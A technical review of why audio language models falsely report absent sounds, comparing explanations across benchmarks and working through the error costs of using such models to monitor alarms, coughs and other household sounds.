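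When a question wrongly presupposes that a sound is present, the choice of method can affect whether a model becomes more or less likely to accept the premise. Soi and colleagues tested four remedies on eight models. One reduced hallucinations on such questions for all eight, while MTI, which intervenes only where a model is uncertain about its next word, increased them for all eight. Perhaps MTI intervenes too rarely when a model accepts a false premise with high confidence.

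### Keeping the real sounds in a description

Descriptions need to be checked for omissions as much as yes-or-no answers do. Sun and colleagues measured both the hallucination rate and coverage, which is how much of the real content a description retains. They also proposed a method for reducing hallucinations. For each sound the model mentions, the method finds the audio positions the model attended to most and compares the internal states there with those of text about various sounds. If too few positions match the sound, the method silences them in the recording, except any that supported sounds depend on, and asks the model for a new description.

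On recordings from AudioSet, the new method lowered Audio Flamingo 3's hallucination rate from 22.7% to 14.9% and raised coverage from 31.8% to 34.1%. Contrast with silence gave a hallucination rate of 20.6% and coverage of 34.2%. On a set of household recordings, the new method lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination rate from 7.9% to 6.5%, but coverage fell from 59.7% to 54.7%. For Step-Audio 2 mini on the AudioSet recordings, it lowered the hallucination rate by only 0.3 points and reduced coverage by 2.7 points.

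Errors in the first step probably explain some of the losses. In a separate test on AudioSet recordings, about 40% of the sounds that the method flagged in Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions were real according to the annotations. The method doesn't protect these sounds, so the new description can leave them out, as happened with the flowing water when the invented goat was removed.

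## Competing explanations of the false yes

No remedy helped every model equally, which suggests that false yeses have more than one cause. There are five main proposals:

- agreement habit: the language model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests
- one-sided training: the training text names sounds that are present and seldom mentions missing ones
- text dominance: the written words outweigh the recording
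- unused information: the model's internal states register whether the sound is there, but the answer doesn't depend on them
- nothing to attend to: attention can pick out a sound, but a missing sound gives it nothing to pick out

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and one-sided training could produce an agreement habit. But they should affect a model's scores differently. An agreement habit or one-sided training should mainly lower the criterion (c), making the model say yes on weak evidence. Unused information, or having nothing to attend to, should mainly lower sensitivity (d′). A model that can't tell present sounds from absent ones could just as easily answer no every time, so these last two explanations need another reason for the yes.

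### Do language models simply agree?

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever they believe, a bias called acquiescence. Language models might have learned it from human text. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five text models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on nine tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause. Four other versions asked for a yes or no: is the clause valid, do you agree that it is valid, don't you agree that it is valid, and do you disagree that it is valid. If models acquiesce, they should say yes more often than they choose "valid" in the neutral version.

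In English, the five models said yes less often than they chose the first option in neutral versions of the same questions. GPT-4o chose the first option for 63% of the 3,394 neutral questions but said yes to only 37% of the yes-or-no versions. Across the five models, "no" answers were 31% to 203% more frequent than choices of the second option. The models showed no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

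Braun concludes that the models tend to say "no" whatever it means, but their answers to the "disagree" questions don't support this. In those questions, "no" means accepting the first option, so GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times if it had been consistent with its neutral choices. It said "no" 1,476 times, and the other four models also said it less often than their neutral choices implied. A tendency to reject the statement would explain the English counts better, as would a bias in the neutral version towards whichever option comes first. Either explanation makes a general habit of agreeing unlikely, at least on legal texts, where the model is given the evidence.

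A more direct test is to ask an audio language model about a recording without supplying one. Khalooei and Sabokrou (2026), in *Does Location Matter?*, did this with questions about Kuan and Lee's mixed recordings. Without the recordings, Qwen2-Audio gave "yes" an average probability of about 0.93, while Audio Flamingo 3 gave it a probability close to zero. With the recordings, Qwen2-Audio answered yes to 87.1% of the questions and Audio Flamingo 3 to 11.0%. Replacing the recording with silence overturned only 10.8% of Qwen2-Audio's correct yes answers but all of Audio Flamingo 3's.

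Qwen2-Audio therefore does have a habit of saying yes, and it probably acquired the habit during audio training. The text models in Braun's study didn't have it, and Audio Flamingo 3, whose language model is Qwen2.5-7B, leans strongly the other way. (Audio Flamingo 3 also received an instruction to answer only yes or no, which may account for part of the difference.)

Correcting for a model's habit of saying yes helps when the model has that habit. Khalooei and Sabokrou measured the model's preference for yes without a recording and subtracted it from the model's answers, much as Audio-Aware Decoding does with silence. This removed 40.7% of Qwen2-Audio's false yeses and 11.1% of its correct ones, but did not improve Audio Flamingo 3. If the preference were exactly 0.93 for every sound, the correction would only raise the probability required for a yes from 50% to about 79%.

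The rate of false yeses can vary even within one model. In the *SpotSound* tests by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio said yes to 22% of absent sounds in one set of recordings and 56% in another. Responses also depend on which answers are offered. When *VocalGrad* asked Kimi-Audio whether a property such as pitch varied during a speech clip, the model said yes for 72.8% of unmodified clips. Some of those answers are defensible, because natural speech does vary. When the choices were "increase", "decrease" and "constant", the model chose "decrease" for about 90% of all clips. This looks more like a default answer for each type of question than a general tendency to agree.

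### Training text that names only what is there

Questions written from captions probably ask mostly about sounds the captions mention. A model trained on them could learn that the answer to "Is there a sound of …?" is usually yes. If this explanation is right, such a model should prefer yes even without a recording, as Qwen2-Audio does. Training on absent sounds should also reduce false alarms without reducing hits, as it did when Kuan and Lee added lists of absent sounds to LISTEN's training text.

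No other explanation has comparable support from a training experiment. But LISTEN still said yes to about a third of absent sounds, so the imbalance can't be the whole cause unless the lists were too short or too inaccurate to correct it.

Audio Flamingo 3's near-zero preference for yes is harder to explain. Training on many questions with the answer no could explain it, but nobody seems to have checked whether the model had such training. Its developers describe it as fully open, so counting those questions should be possible. A finer test would compare individual sounds. If captions create the preference, a model without a recording should favour yes more strongly for dogs and birds than for sounds that captions rarely mention. Khalooei and Sabokrou report nearly equal averages for Qwen2-Audio's correct and false yeses (0.935 and 0.928), but the same sound can appear in both groups, so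 the averages could match even if the preference varied a lot from sound to sound.

### When the text outweighs the audio

If text outweighs audio, a model should report a sound that the text describes as present and deny one that it describes as absent. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the first prediction in *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025). They gave seven models a recording, a question and a written description that was faithful, false or irrelevant, and the prompt warned that the description might be inaccurate. On questions about everyday sounds, Qwen-Audio-Chat was right 87.8% of the time without a description and 1.7% of the time with a false one. Audio Flamingo 2 was affected least, falling from 68.0% to 35.3%. With an irrelevant description, Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy was 87.9%, so extra text alone doesn't cause the drop.

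GPT-4o wrote the false descriptions to contradict the right answers, which makes them much stronger than an ordinary question such as "Is there a dog?", which names a dog without claiming that there is one. The results therefore apply more to questions that presuppose a sound, for which Seth and colleagues also found less attention to the audio. Text dominance would also explain why models in MISHAP-Bench often accepted denials of audible sounds.

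Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, separated spoken words from written ones. Their benchmark has 2,756 speech clips, some of which contradict the speaker's tone of voice, the background noise or the speaker's identity. For background noise, a voice might talk about a kitchen over the sound of traffic, and the question is what environment the background sounds suggest. There are three levels of interference:

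1. The spoken words contradict the background.
2. The spoken words match the background, but a written prompt contradicts it.
3. Both the spoken words and the prompt point to the wrong environment.

Qwen3-Omni did best on background noise, with accuracies of 14.3%, 29.8% and 7.9% at the three levels. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 7.9%, 9.1% and 2.3%, and GPT-4o-Audio scored 0.7%, 2.4% and 0.0%. Human listeners identified 75% of a sample of 100 background items, so most backgrounds were audible. Refusals don't explain GPT-4o-Audio's poor results, at least on tone of voice, since it named the emotion correctly 93.6% of the time when the prompt stated it. When the words and the prompt both suggested the wrong emotion, it followed them 99.7% of the time.

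Xiong and colleagues argue that the models perceive the sounds but don't rely on them. Their evidence is an "acoustic sensitivity" score, often above 60%, which measures how often the judge's verdict changes between a matched clip and a mismatched one. But a model that ignored the background and answered "kitchen" whenever the speaker mentioned one would score 100%, because the judge would mark it correct on the matched clip and wrong on the mismatched one. The benchmark shows that text dominates the answers, but this score can't show that the models heard the background sounds.

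Text dominance also does not easily explain how models answer plain questions. When Seth and colleagues asked Audio Flamingo 3 directly about random absent sounds, it rejected nearly all of them, even though each question named the sound.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Evidence that a model registers something it doesn't report has to come from its internal states. *VocalGrad* looked for such evidence using changes in speech. Each of its 21,600 clips contains one of nine kinds of change, such as rising volume, falling pitch or increasing noise, and the model must say whether the property increases or decreases. Human listeners averaged 94.4% on a sample, while the best model, Kimi-Audio, scored 51.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models also struggled when pure tones replaced speech, with the highest score for any model on any of the four changes tested being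 64.2%.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal states. For changes in volume, noise and roughness, the probes were almost perfect even at the last layer. For the other changes, much of the information was available in the language model's early layers but faded in later ones.

Retraining Kimi-Audio supported this division. Adjusting only its output head, the part that turns the final state into word probabilities, raised accuracy to 98.6% for noise and 88.2% for volume but only 57.0% for pitch. Adjusting all the linear layers raised pitch accuracy to 98.7%. Kimi-Audio's final state evidently contained usable information about noise and volume, but the original output head did not map it to the right word. The information about pitch had become hard to use before it reached the final state.

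This evidence concerns changes such as volume and noise, not absent events. Unlike a rise in volume, a missing bark leaves no trace in the recording, so the same probes might do much worse at telling clips with a faint bark from clips without one. Whisper is a closer case, because Aparin and colleagues could detect its invented text from the encoder's states. Another is a single clip in the captioning study by Sun and colleagues, for which the model invented a goat. The internal states for the flowing water, which was real, resembled those for text about water, while the states for the goat resembled those for text about something else.

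### Can attention find a gap?

The last explanation comes from research on text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice omissions. It gave 14 models a document (a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes) and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, then asked which were missing. Scores are F1, which penalises both missed omissions and lines wrongly listed as missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the highest average, 71.2%, but scored only 30.9% on code changes. GPT-4o averaged 42.0% and Mixtral-8x7B 14.7%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

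Fu and colleagues found that insertions were much easier to detect than deletions. When they added lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. They suggest that attention is responsible. Attention compares a query with keys, which are vectors that represent earlier tokens, and a deleted line has no keys in the copy. Consistent with this explanation, putting the words "missing line" at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 83.3% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%.

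The marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader, whatever kind of memory or attention it has. The insertion test isn't an exact counterpart either, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem. A better comparison would use the same two documents and swap their roles, so that the deleted lines become added ones.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) applies the idea to language models that check clinical notes. It adds that a judge can't use the marker, because a judge that knew where to put it would already have the answer. An automated search for better instructions produced a prompt that had the judge list items, which turns one question about absence into many about presence. The nearest equivalent for audio, describing the clip first, mostly made models less likely to say yes.

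For audio, this explanation is a hypothesis. Fu and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to other kinds of input, although they expect those to be harder. An audio model has no original recording to compare with, only a question that names a sound. If the question names a bark and the recording has none, the model could attend to whatever resembles one. That would help explain why plausible sounds are harder to reject, but so would a model's confusing similar sounds. The hypothesis also has to explain why Qwen2.5-Omni, which uses attention like the others, rejected nearly all random absent sounds in *HalluAudio*.

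### Which results separate the explanations

| Experiment | Result | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions to text models (Braun) | Fewer yeses in English than neutral choices imply | – | An agreement habit inherited from the text model |
| Questions without a recording (Khalooei and Sabokrou) | Yes probability about 0.93 for Qwen2-Audio, near 0 for Audio Flamingo 3 | An agreement habit in some audio models | A habit common to all of them |
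| Lists of absent sounds in training (Kuan and Lee) | 23 points fewer false alarms, same hit rate | One-sided training | A habit that training data can't change |
| Questions that deny an audible sound (Soi and colleagues) | Hallucinations on 39–68% of them | Text dominance | A bias towards reporting sounds as the only cause |
| False written description (Wang and colleagues) | Accuracy down from 87.8% to 1.7% for Qwen-Audio-Chat | Text dominance, where the text makes a claim | – |
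| Probes and retrained output head (*VocalGrad*) | Noise and volume recoverable from the final state, pitch much less so | Unused information, for some changes | Unused information as a general account |
| Markers at the gaps (Fu and colleagues) | Average up from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nothing to attend to, in text | – |

The table leaves out poor handling of negation in text, which spoils searches for "rain without thunder", because a plain question about a dog contains no negation. It also leaves out busy scenes, which lower sensitivity, because several of the explanations would predict that effect.

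The best-supported explanation depends on the model and the question. For Qwen2-Audio and direct questions, it is a preference for yes that probably comes from audio training. For Audio Flamingo 3, which says no by default but accepts most false premises, text dominance fits much better. The evidence for the other two explanations comes from tasks too different from listening for a missing sound to show how much they contribute.

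### A decisive test

The studies so far change one thing at a time, in different models and on different recordings. A single experiment could bring the pieces together:

1. Mix a known background with one event, such as a bark, at several levels of loudness. Keep an identical copy without the bark, and another with a filler sound of equal loudness in its place.
2. Ask the model the same direct question about every version. Repeat the question with a sentence that asserts the bark, with a sentence that denies it, and with no recording at all.
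3. Calculate d′ and c from the answers at each level of loudness.
4. Train probes on the encoder's output and on the language model's last layer, using different backgrounds, and calculate their d′ on the same mixtures.
5. Have human listeners answer the same questions, to establish which barks are audible.

Suppose listeners reach a d′ of 3 and the model's answers reach only 1. If the encoder probe also gets about 1, the encoder has probably lost the bark, which none of the five explanations covers. If both probes get close to 3, the information is present in the model but the answers don't use it. If the answers instead match the probes and the listeners but c is far below zero, the model detects the bark well enough but answers yes too readily. Text dominance would appear as a large difference between the asserting and denying sentences.

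Testing the attention hypothesis requires longer recordings. Any listener does worse on those, so the results would support the hypothesis only if the model's d′ fell faster than that of the humans and the probes. To find out where a preference for yes comes from, developers would also have to ask the text model the no-recording questions before and after its audio training.

Khalooei and Sabokrou have already tried part of this. When they mixed a real example of a sound into clips for which Qwen2-Audio had correctly said no, 73.1% of its answers changed to yes, so the recording clearly affects its answers. In a separate test, they took 608 mixtures for which the model had said yes and silenced exactly the stretch with the inserted sound. Only 16.8% of the answers changed to no, compared with 3.1% when they silenced a random stretch. But Qwen2-Audio says yes so readily that it may have done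 so for many of these clips even before the insertion, and in those cases silencing the sound would not be expected to change the answer. The paired design would identify those cases by also testing each clip before the insertion. With a hit rate near 90% and a false-alarm rate near 10%, about 2,000 pairs at each level of loudness would determine d′ to within roughly 0.1.

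## What a yes or a no is worth in use

If a monitor records a room continuously and a model checks each ten-second clip for a smoke alarm, the model answers 8,640 questions a day. Nearly all of the clips contain no smoke alarm, so even a small false-alarm rate produces a lot of false alarms.

### A day of ten-second clips

Lee and colleagues measured both error rates for Qwen3-Omni under two wordings. "Can you hear a sound of …?" gave 91.8% hits and 11.5% false alarms, and "Is there any occurrence of …?" gave 86.4% and 5.6%. If the alarm sounds in 1 clip of 100, or about 14 minutes a day, those rates imply the following:

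| | "Can you hear …?" | "Is there any occurrence of …?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes answers to the 86 clips with the alarm | 79 | 75 |
| Yes answers to the 8,554 clips without it | 984 | 479 |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 7% | 13% |
| Share of no answers that are wrong | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| False alarms on a day without the alarm | about 990 | about 480 |

Most homes have far less than 14 minutes of alarm a day. One five-minute alarm a year would fill 30 of the year's 3.15 million clips. With the second wording, the monitor would give about 26 correct yes answers and 177,000 false ones.

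A stricter threshold can't fix this at the model's present sensitivity. Averaging one false alarm a day would require a false-alarm rate of 0.012%. At that rate, Qwen3-Omni, with a d′ of about 2.7, would catch only 16% of the alarm clips, based on the signal detection formulas. Catching 90% would require a d′ of about 5.

These benchmark rates may not hold in a real room. Lee and colleagues filtered out absent sounds that resembled something in the clip, so the test had no questions about an absent alarm in clips with a very similar beep. A kitchen full of beeping appliances could therefore lead to more wrong yes answers. But the rates are averages over 578 types of event, and models may make fewer errors on a smoke alarm because it is louder and more distinctive than most. A quiet room at night is also unlike the captioned clips in the test, and it is hard to predict how that would affect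 the error rates.

Errors in successive clips aren't independent either. If the model mistakes an extractor fan for an alarm, it will probably do so repeatedly. The 480 false alarms might then form a few dozen episodes, which would be less of a nuisance. But this also makes it less effective to wait for three yes answers in a row. With independent errors, that rule would leave one or two false alerts a day. If half the false yeses were immediately followed by another, it would leave about 120 a day. A long alarm gives the model many chances to answer yes three times in a row, unless the model consistently misses it, for instance because the alarm is behind a closed door.

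### When a lean towards yes helps

The first wording produces twice as many false "yes" answers, but its "no" answers are more reliable. By Bayes' rule, a "no" multiplies the odds that an alarm is present by 0.09 under the first wording and 0.14 under the second. If the chance of an alarm was 50% beforehand, a "no" lowers it to 8.5% under the first wording and 12.6% under the second.

This only works if the model can hear the sound at all. In *HalluAudio*, Kimi-Audio's rare "no" answers carried no information about the recording.

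Suppressing false alarms makes the model miss more sounds that are present. Switching from the first wording to the second halves the false alarms, but the model misses 14 of every 100 alarm clips instead of 8. Remedies that change the model's behaviour more strongly can make it miss even more. For example, when SALMONN-13B described each clip before answering, it gave far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the sounds that were present.

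### What models leave out of their descriptions

A monitor could instead ask the model to describe each clip and search the description for an alarm. In *SCENEBench*, Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026) tested this kind of listening with tasks based on assistive technology and industrial noise monitoring. They mixed everyday sounds into spoken dialogue to make 4,000 clips. Each model first described what it could hear. If it left out the background sound, they asked for it specifically. The model also had to pick the sound from four options.

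Other tasks covered motion and vocal sounds. For motion, the researchers changed the volume of 2,000 clips so that the source seemed to approach, recede or move back and forth. For vocal sounds, models had to identify coughs, laughs and similar sounds from a list. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Background sound, unprompted | Background sound, after follow-up | Background sound, four options | Motion, after follow-up | Coughs |
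|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 49.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini | 8.6% | 10.9% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.3% | 30.1% | 60.2% | 57.2% | 74.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.6% | 32.8% | 74.2% | 20.2% | 95.6% |
| DeSTA2 | 2.9% | 6.4% | 24.9% | 22.4% | 26.3% |

(The paper gives the Gemini version as 1.5 in one place and 2.5 in another.)

A description that doesn't mention an alarm is very weak evidence that there was none. Even if GPT-4o never invented background sounds, a description that didn't mention one would lower the odds that it was present by only about 6%. In 75% of its errors on this task, GPT-4o transcribed the speech and ignored the background.

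Iyer and colleagues write that models did much better when asked specifically about the background, but this follow-up question raised scores by less than 4 points for four of the five models. Audio Flamingo 3 gained 12 points. Offering four options helped more, except for GPT-4o, which scored 8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals may explain that score, since the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. For motion, the follow-up raised scores by 12 to 50 points.

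The models did better on natural recordings of background sounds, averaging 45% unprompted and 72% with four options. In many of these recordings, the sound didn't overlap the speech for the whole clip. There were only 20 recordings, so the 95% interval for a score of 70% runs from 47% to 87%. On 20 natural recordings of motion, the models averaged 15% after the follow-up.

Every clip in *SCENEBench* contains the target sound, so the benchmark measures omissions but not false alarms. The follow-up prompt also presupposes the sound, since it says the model failed to mention the background noise and asks for a description. If a clip had no background noise, the model might well invent some in response. The motion question similarly asks how the listener's position changes relative to the source, and the source moves in every clip. A developer who uses these prompts to recover missed sounds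 should first test them on recordings that don't contain those sounds.

### Three uses with different costs

The two errors rarely cost the same. If π is the share of clips that contain the sound, then:

- expected cost per clip = π × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × F × cost of a false alarm

When 1 clip in 100 contains an alarm, the first wording for Qwen3-Omni does less harm on average only if missing an alarm is more than about 108 times as harmful as reporting one that isn't there.

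No deaf user who depends on alerts would tolerate 990 of them a day. They would ignore the alerts or switch the monitor off, and would then miss real alarms too, including smoke alarms, which could be fatal. The formula leaves this out because it assigns the same harm to each false alarm, however many there are, which makes the danger of a missed smoke alarm seem to justify almost any number of them. A deaf user also can't check an alert by playing back the recording, so a written history of recent sounds, like the timeline in Google's *Important household sounds become more accessible*, is more useful. It can show, for example, that a dog started barking after a siren. Iyer and colleagues recommend that such systems show calibrated uncertainty and have a fallback, because missed sirens and false alarms cause different harms.

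After a real alarm, someone might ask the model whether it is still sounding. A false yes keeps people outside longer than necessary, while a false no could send them back into danger. The more lenient wording of the question is better here because it produces more reliable "no" answers. It also helps if the model detected the same alarm through the same microphone a few minutes earlier, because the user then knows that the model could pick it up. Even a correct no shows only that the alarm is silent, and the fire may still be burning.

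A record that a patient did not cough is harder to get right. An eight-hour night has 2,880 clips. Even if the patient never coughs, Qwen3-Omni's lower false-alarm rate would produce about 160 reported coughs. A much stricter threshold would give clean records to patients who didn't cough, but also to some who did. A single soft cough may occupy just one clip, so the model has one chance to detect it, compared with dozens for an alarm. As with Whisper's invented sentences, someone may read the record much later without access to the recording. "No cough detected", with the measured hit rate next to it, would be more accurate than "the patient did not cough". The cough scores in *SCENEBench* don't provide that hit rate, because the models were told that each clip contained one of the listed vocal sounds.

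### What makers of sound-recognition features advise

Several companies already offer sound monitoring but warn users against depending on it. Apple tells users not to rely on its Sound Recognition feature where they could be harmed, in high-risk or emergency situations, or for navigation. Google's sound detection feature can detect the sound of a smoke alarm but not smoke, and according to *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays*, it doesn't replace an alarm system and can't contact the emergency services.

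Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs* describe alerts from Echo speakers as informational and advise users to listen to the recording and judge for themselves. They also say the feature may not detect every smoke or carbon monoxide alarm. Google's *Sound Notifications* help page, which covers a similar feature on Android phones, lists smoke alarms and sirens among the available sounds but gives no warning about emergencies.

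Amazon's detectors don't appear to be language models. An Echo detects alarms with the same technology it uses for its wake word, by checking for a matching acoustic pattern. Amazon Science's *The science behind an Amazon Echo feature that helped save a puppy* describes small, efficient models that use repeating patterns to tell an alarm from a beeping appliance. Apple attributes its feature to "on-device intelligence", and neither its page nor Google's help pages name the type of model. But both companies offer a set list of sounds (Apple's has 15, plus any that the user trains), which suggests dedicated classifiers.

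The warnings therefore don't show how often audio language models fail, but they do show that companies are cautious even about detectors built for a few sounds. These detectors may also produce far fewer false alarms than audio language models. Reviewed's *Alexa Emergency Assist review* reports about one false alert a week for breaking glass over three or four weeks, apparently set off by television. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5.6% per clip would produce about 3,400 a week. The review's figure comes from one household and one kind of sound, and the review didn't measure how often the detector missed real breaking glass.

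### A test before deployment

Published scores for the newest models can't replace a test of the actual device. Soi and colleagues report that Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated on 36.5% of their questions overall. Every question either contains a misleading premise or asks for details that there isn't enough evidence to give. The benchmark has no plain presence questions, so hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated from it. Qwen3-Omni, released in 2025, seems to be among the newest models with both rates measured on a large set of named sounds. The models tested in *SCENEBench* are mostly older.

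A developer could run the following test:

1. Record the target sound through the intended device, at several distances and volumes. Make a matching recording of each scene without it.
2. Add plausible absent sounds. For a smoke alarm, these could include a microwave, a reversing lorry and an alarm in a television drama.
3. Repeat the pairs in crowded scenes. Iyer and colleagues suggest varying the level of speech relative to the background from −10 to +10 decibels.
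4. Ask about every clip in several wordings.
5. Ask presupposing questions about the same clips, such as "How long has the alarm been sounding?"
6. Report hits, false alarms and refusals separately for each condition, and separate refusals on clips with the target from those on clips without it.
7. Run the chosen setup on several days of continuous recording without the target, and count both false alarms and the episodes they form.

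Developers should choose the wording and threshold on one set of recordings and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise, the chosen setup will look better than it is.

The number of clips needed depends on the claim. If a test of n independent clips produces no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. A hundred alarm clips without a miss would support a hit rate of at least 97%. Supporting a claim of less than one false alarm a day would take about 26,000 clips without a false alarm, or three full days of audio. Because neighbouring clips resemble each other, the real test should run longer. Amazon suggests pressing the smoke alarm's test button for at least 30 seconds to check that an Echo responds. This is a sensible test for misses in that room, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

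### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The easiest safeguard is to ask directly whether the sound is present, and to ask for details only after a yes. In the seagull experiments, Gemini 3 Pro accepted far fewer plausible absent sounds when asked directly (22%) than when given a question that assumed they were present. If it answered the direct question the same way in a two-step system, it could invent details for at most 22% of those sounds. Seth, Kumar and colleagues asked the questions separately, so they didn't test this sequence. The safeguard would do little for R1-AQA, which accepted most absent sounds even when asked directly.

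Stronger evidence supports using a dedicated detector with a set threshold, at least for speech. In one test, the speech detector Silero removed nearly all the detected hallucinations from Whisper's transcripts. Iyer and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with a pipeline that separates speech from other sounds and then classifies them. A detector's main advantage is that it scores each clip, so a developer can set its threshold using days of ordinary recordings.

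A language model can provide a score too, such as the confidence measured in the multi-event study. In that study, the models were highly confident in most of their correct answers, while their confidence in wrong answers was spread more evenly. A stricter threshold should therefore remove many false alarms but leave some confident ones. It would probably reject more real sounds in busy scenes, where the models were less confident in their correct answers.

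Sun and colleagues set a threshold on internal evidence instead, requiring a minimum number of matching audio positions for each sound in a description. They chose the settings on 200 clips per dataset and tested them on 500 others. Their method can't score sounds outside its list of categories, and it checks only sounds in the description, so it can't recover an alarm that the model left out.

Another option is to ask the model to check its own answer. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that asks whether audible evidence directly supports a proposed answer, and tells the model to ignore plausibility and outside knowledge. But the model must again choose between two words, true and false, so a model that tends to say yes may also tend to say true. The same paired clips could test for this.

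An "unclear" answer lets the model avoid guessing, but the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of question. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) tested models on questions without a valid answer, including some that don't fit the recording. The models often answered anyway, though explicit prompting and reasoning recovered much of their ability to abstain. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) cites earlier work in which permission to say "I don't know" made models refuse questions that the audio did answer. It instead uses a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal states before the model replies. The probe could identify which unanswerable questions the model was going to answer, whereas measuring how much several sampled replies varied did no better than chance. These questions were about speech, so the probe would still need testing on questions about absent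 sounds such as alarms or coughs.

Adding an "unclear" option doesn't improve the model's ability to tell clips with an alarm from clips without one. Suppose the model has a d′ of 2.6 and answers "unclear" for anything between two thresholds. If the developer sets them to allow a false yes for 1% of clips without an alarm and a false no for 2% of clips with one, the equal-spread formulas give "unclear" for about 28% of the clips without an alarm. A day without the alarm would then produce 86 false yeses and about 2,400 unclear answers, and somebody would have to decide how to handle the unclear ones.

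People can review only a limited number of alerts. The reviewer of Amazon's feature dismissed each false alert after a quick listen, which is easy once a week. Checking 480 ten-second clips a day would take 80 minutes, and someone tired of false alarms could easily dismiss a real one. Playing back alerts also can't reveal alarms the model missed. To find those, someone would have to listen to a sample of the clips that got a "no". If 1 clip in 100 contains an alarm and the prompt uses the stricter wording, about one "no" in 690 is wrong, so finding a single missed alarm would take nearly two hours of listening on average.
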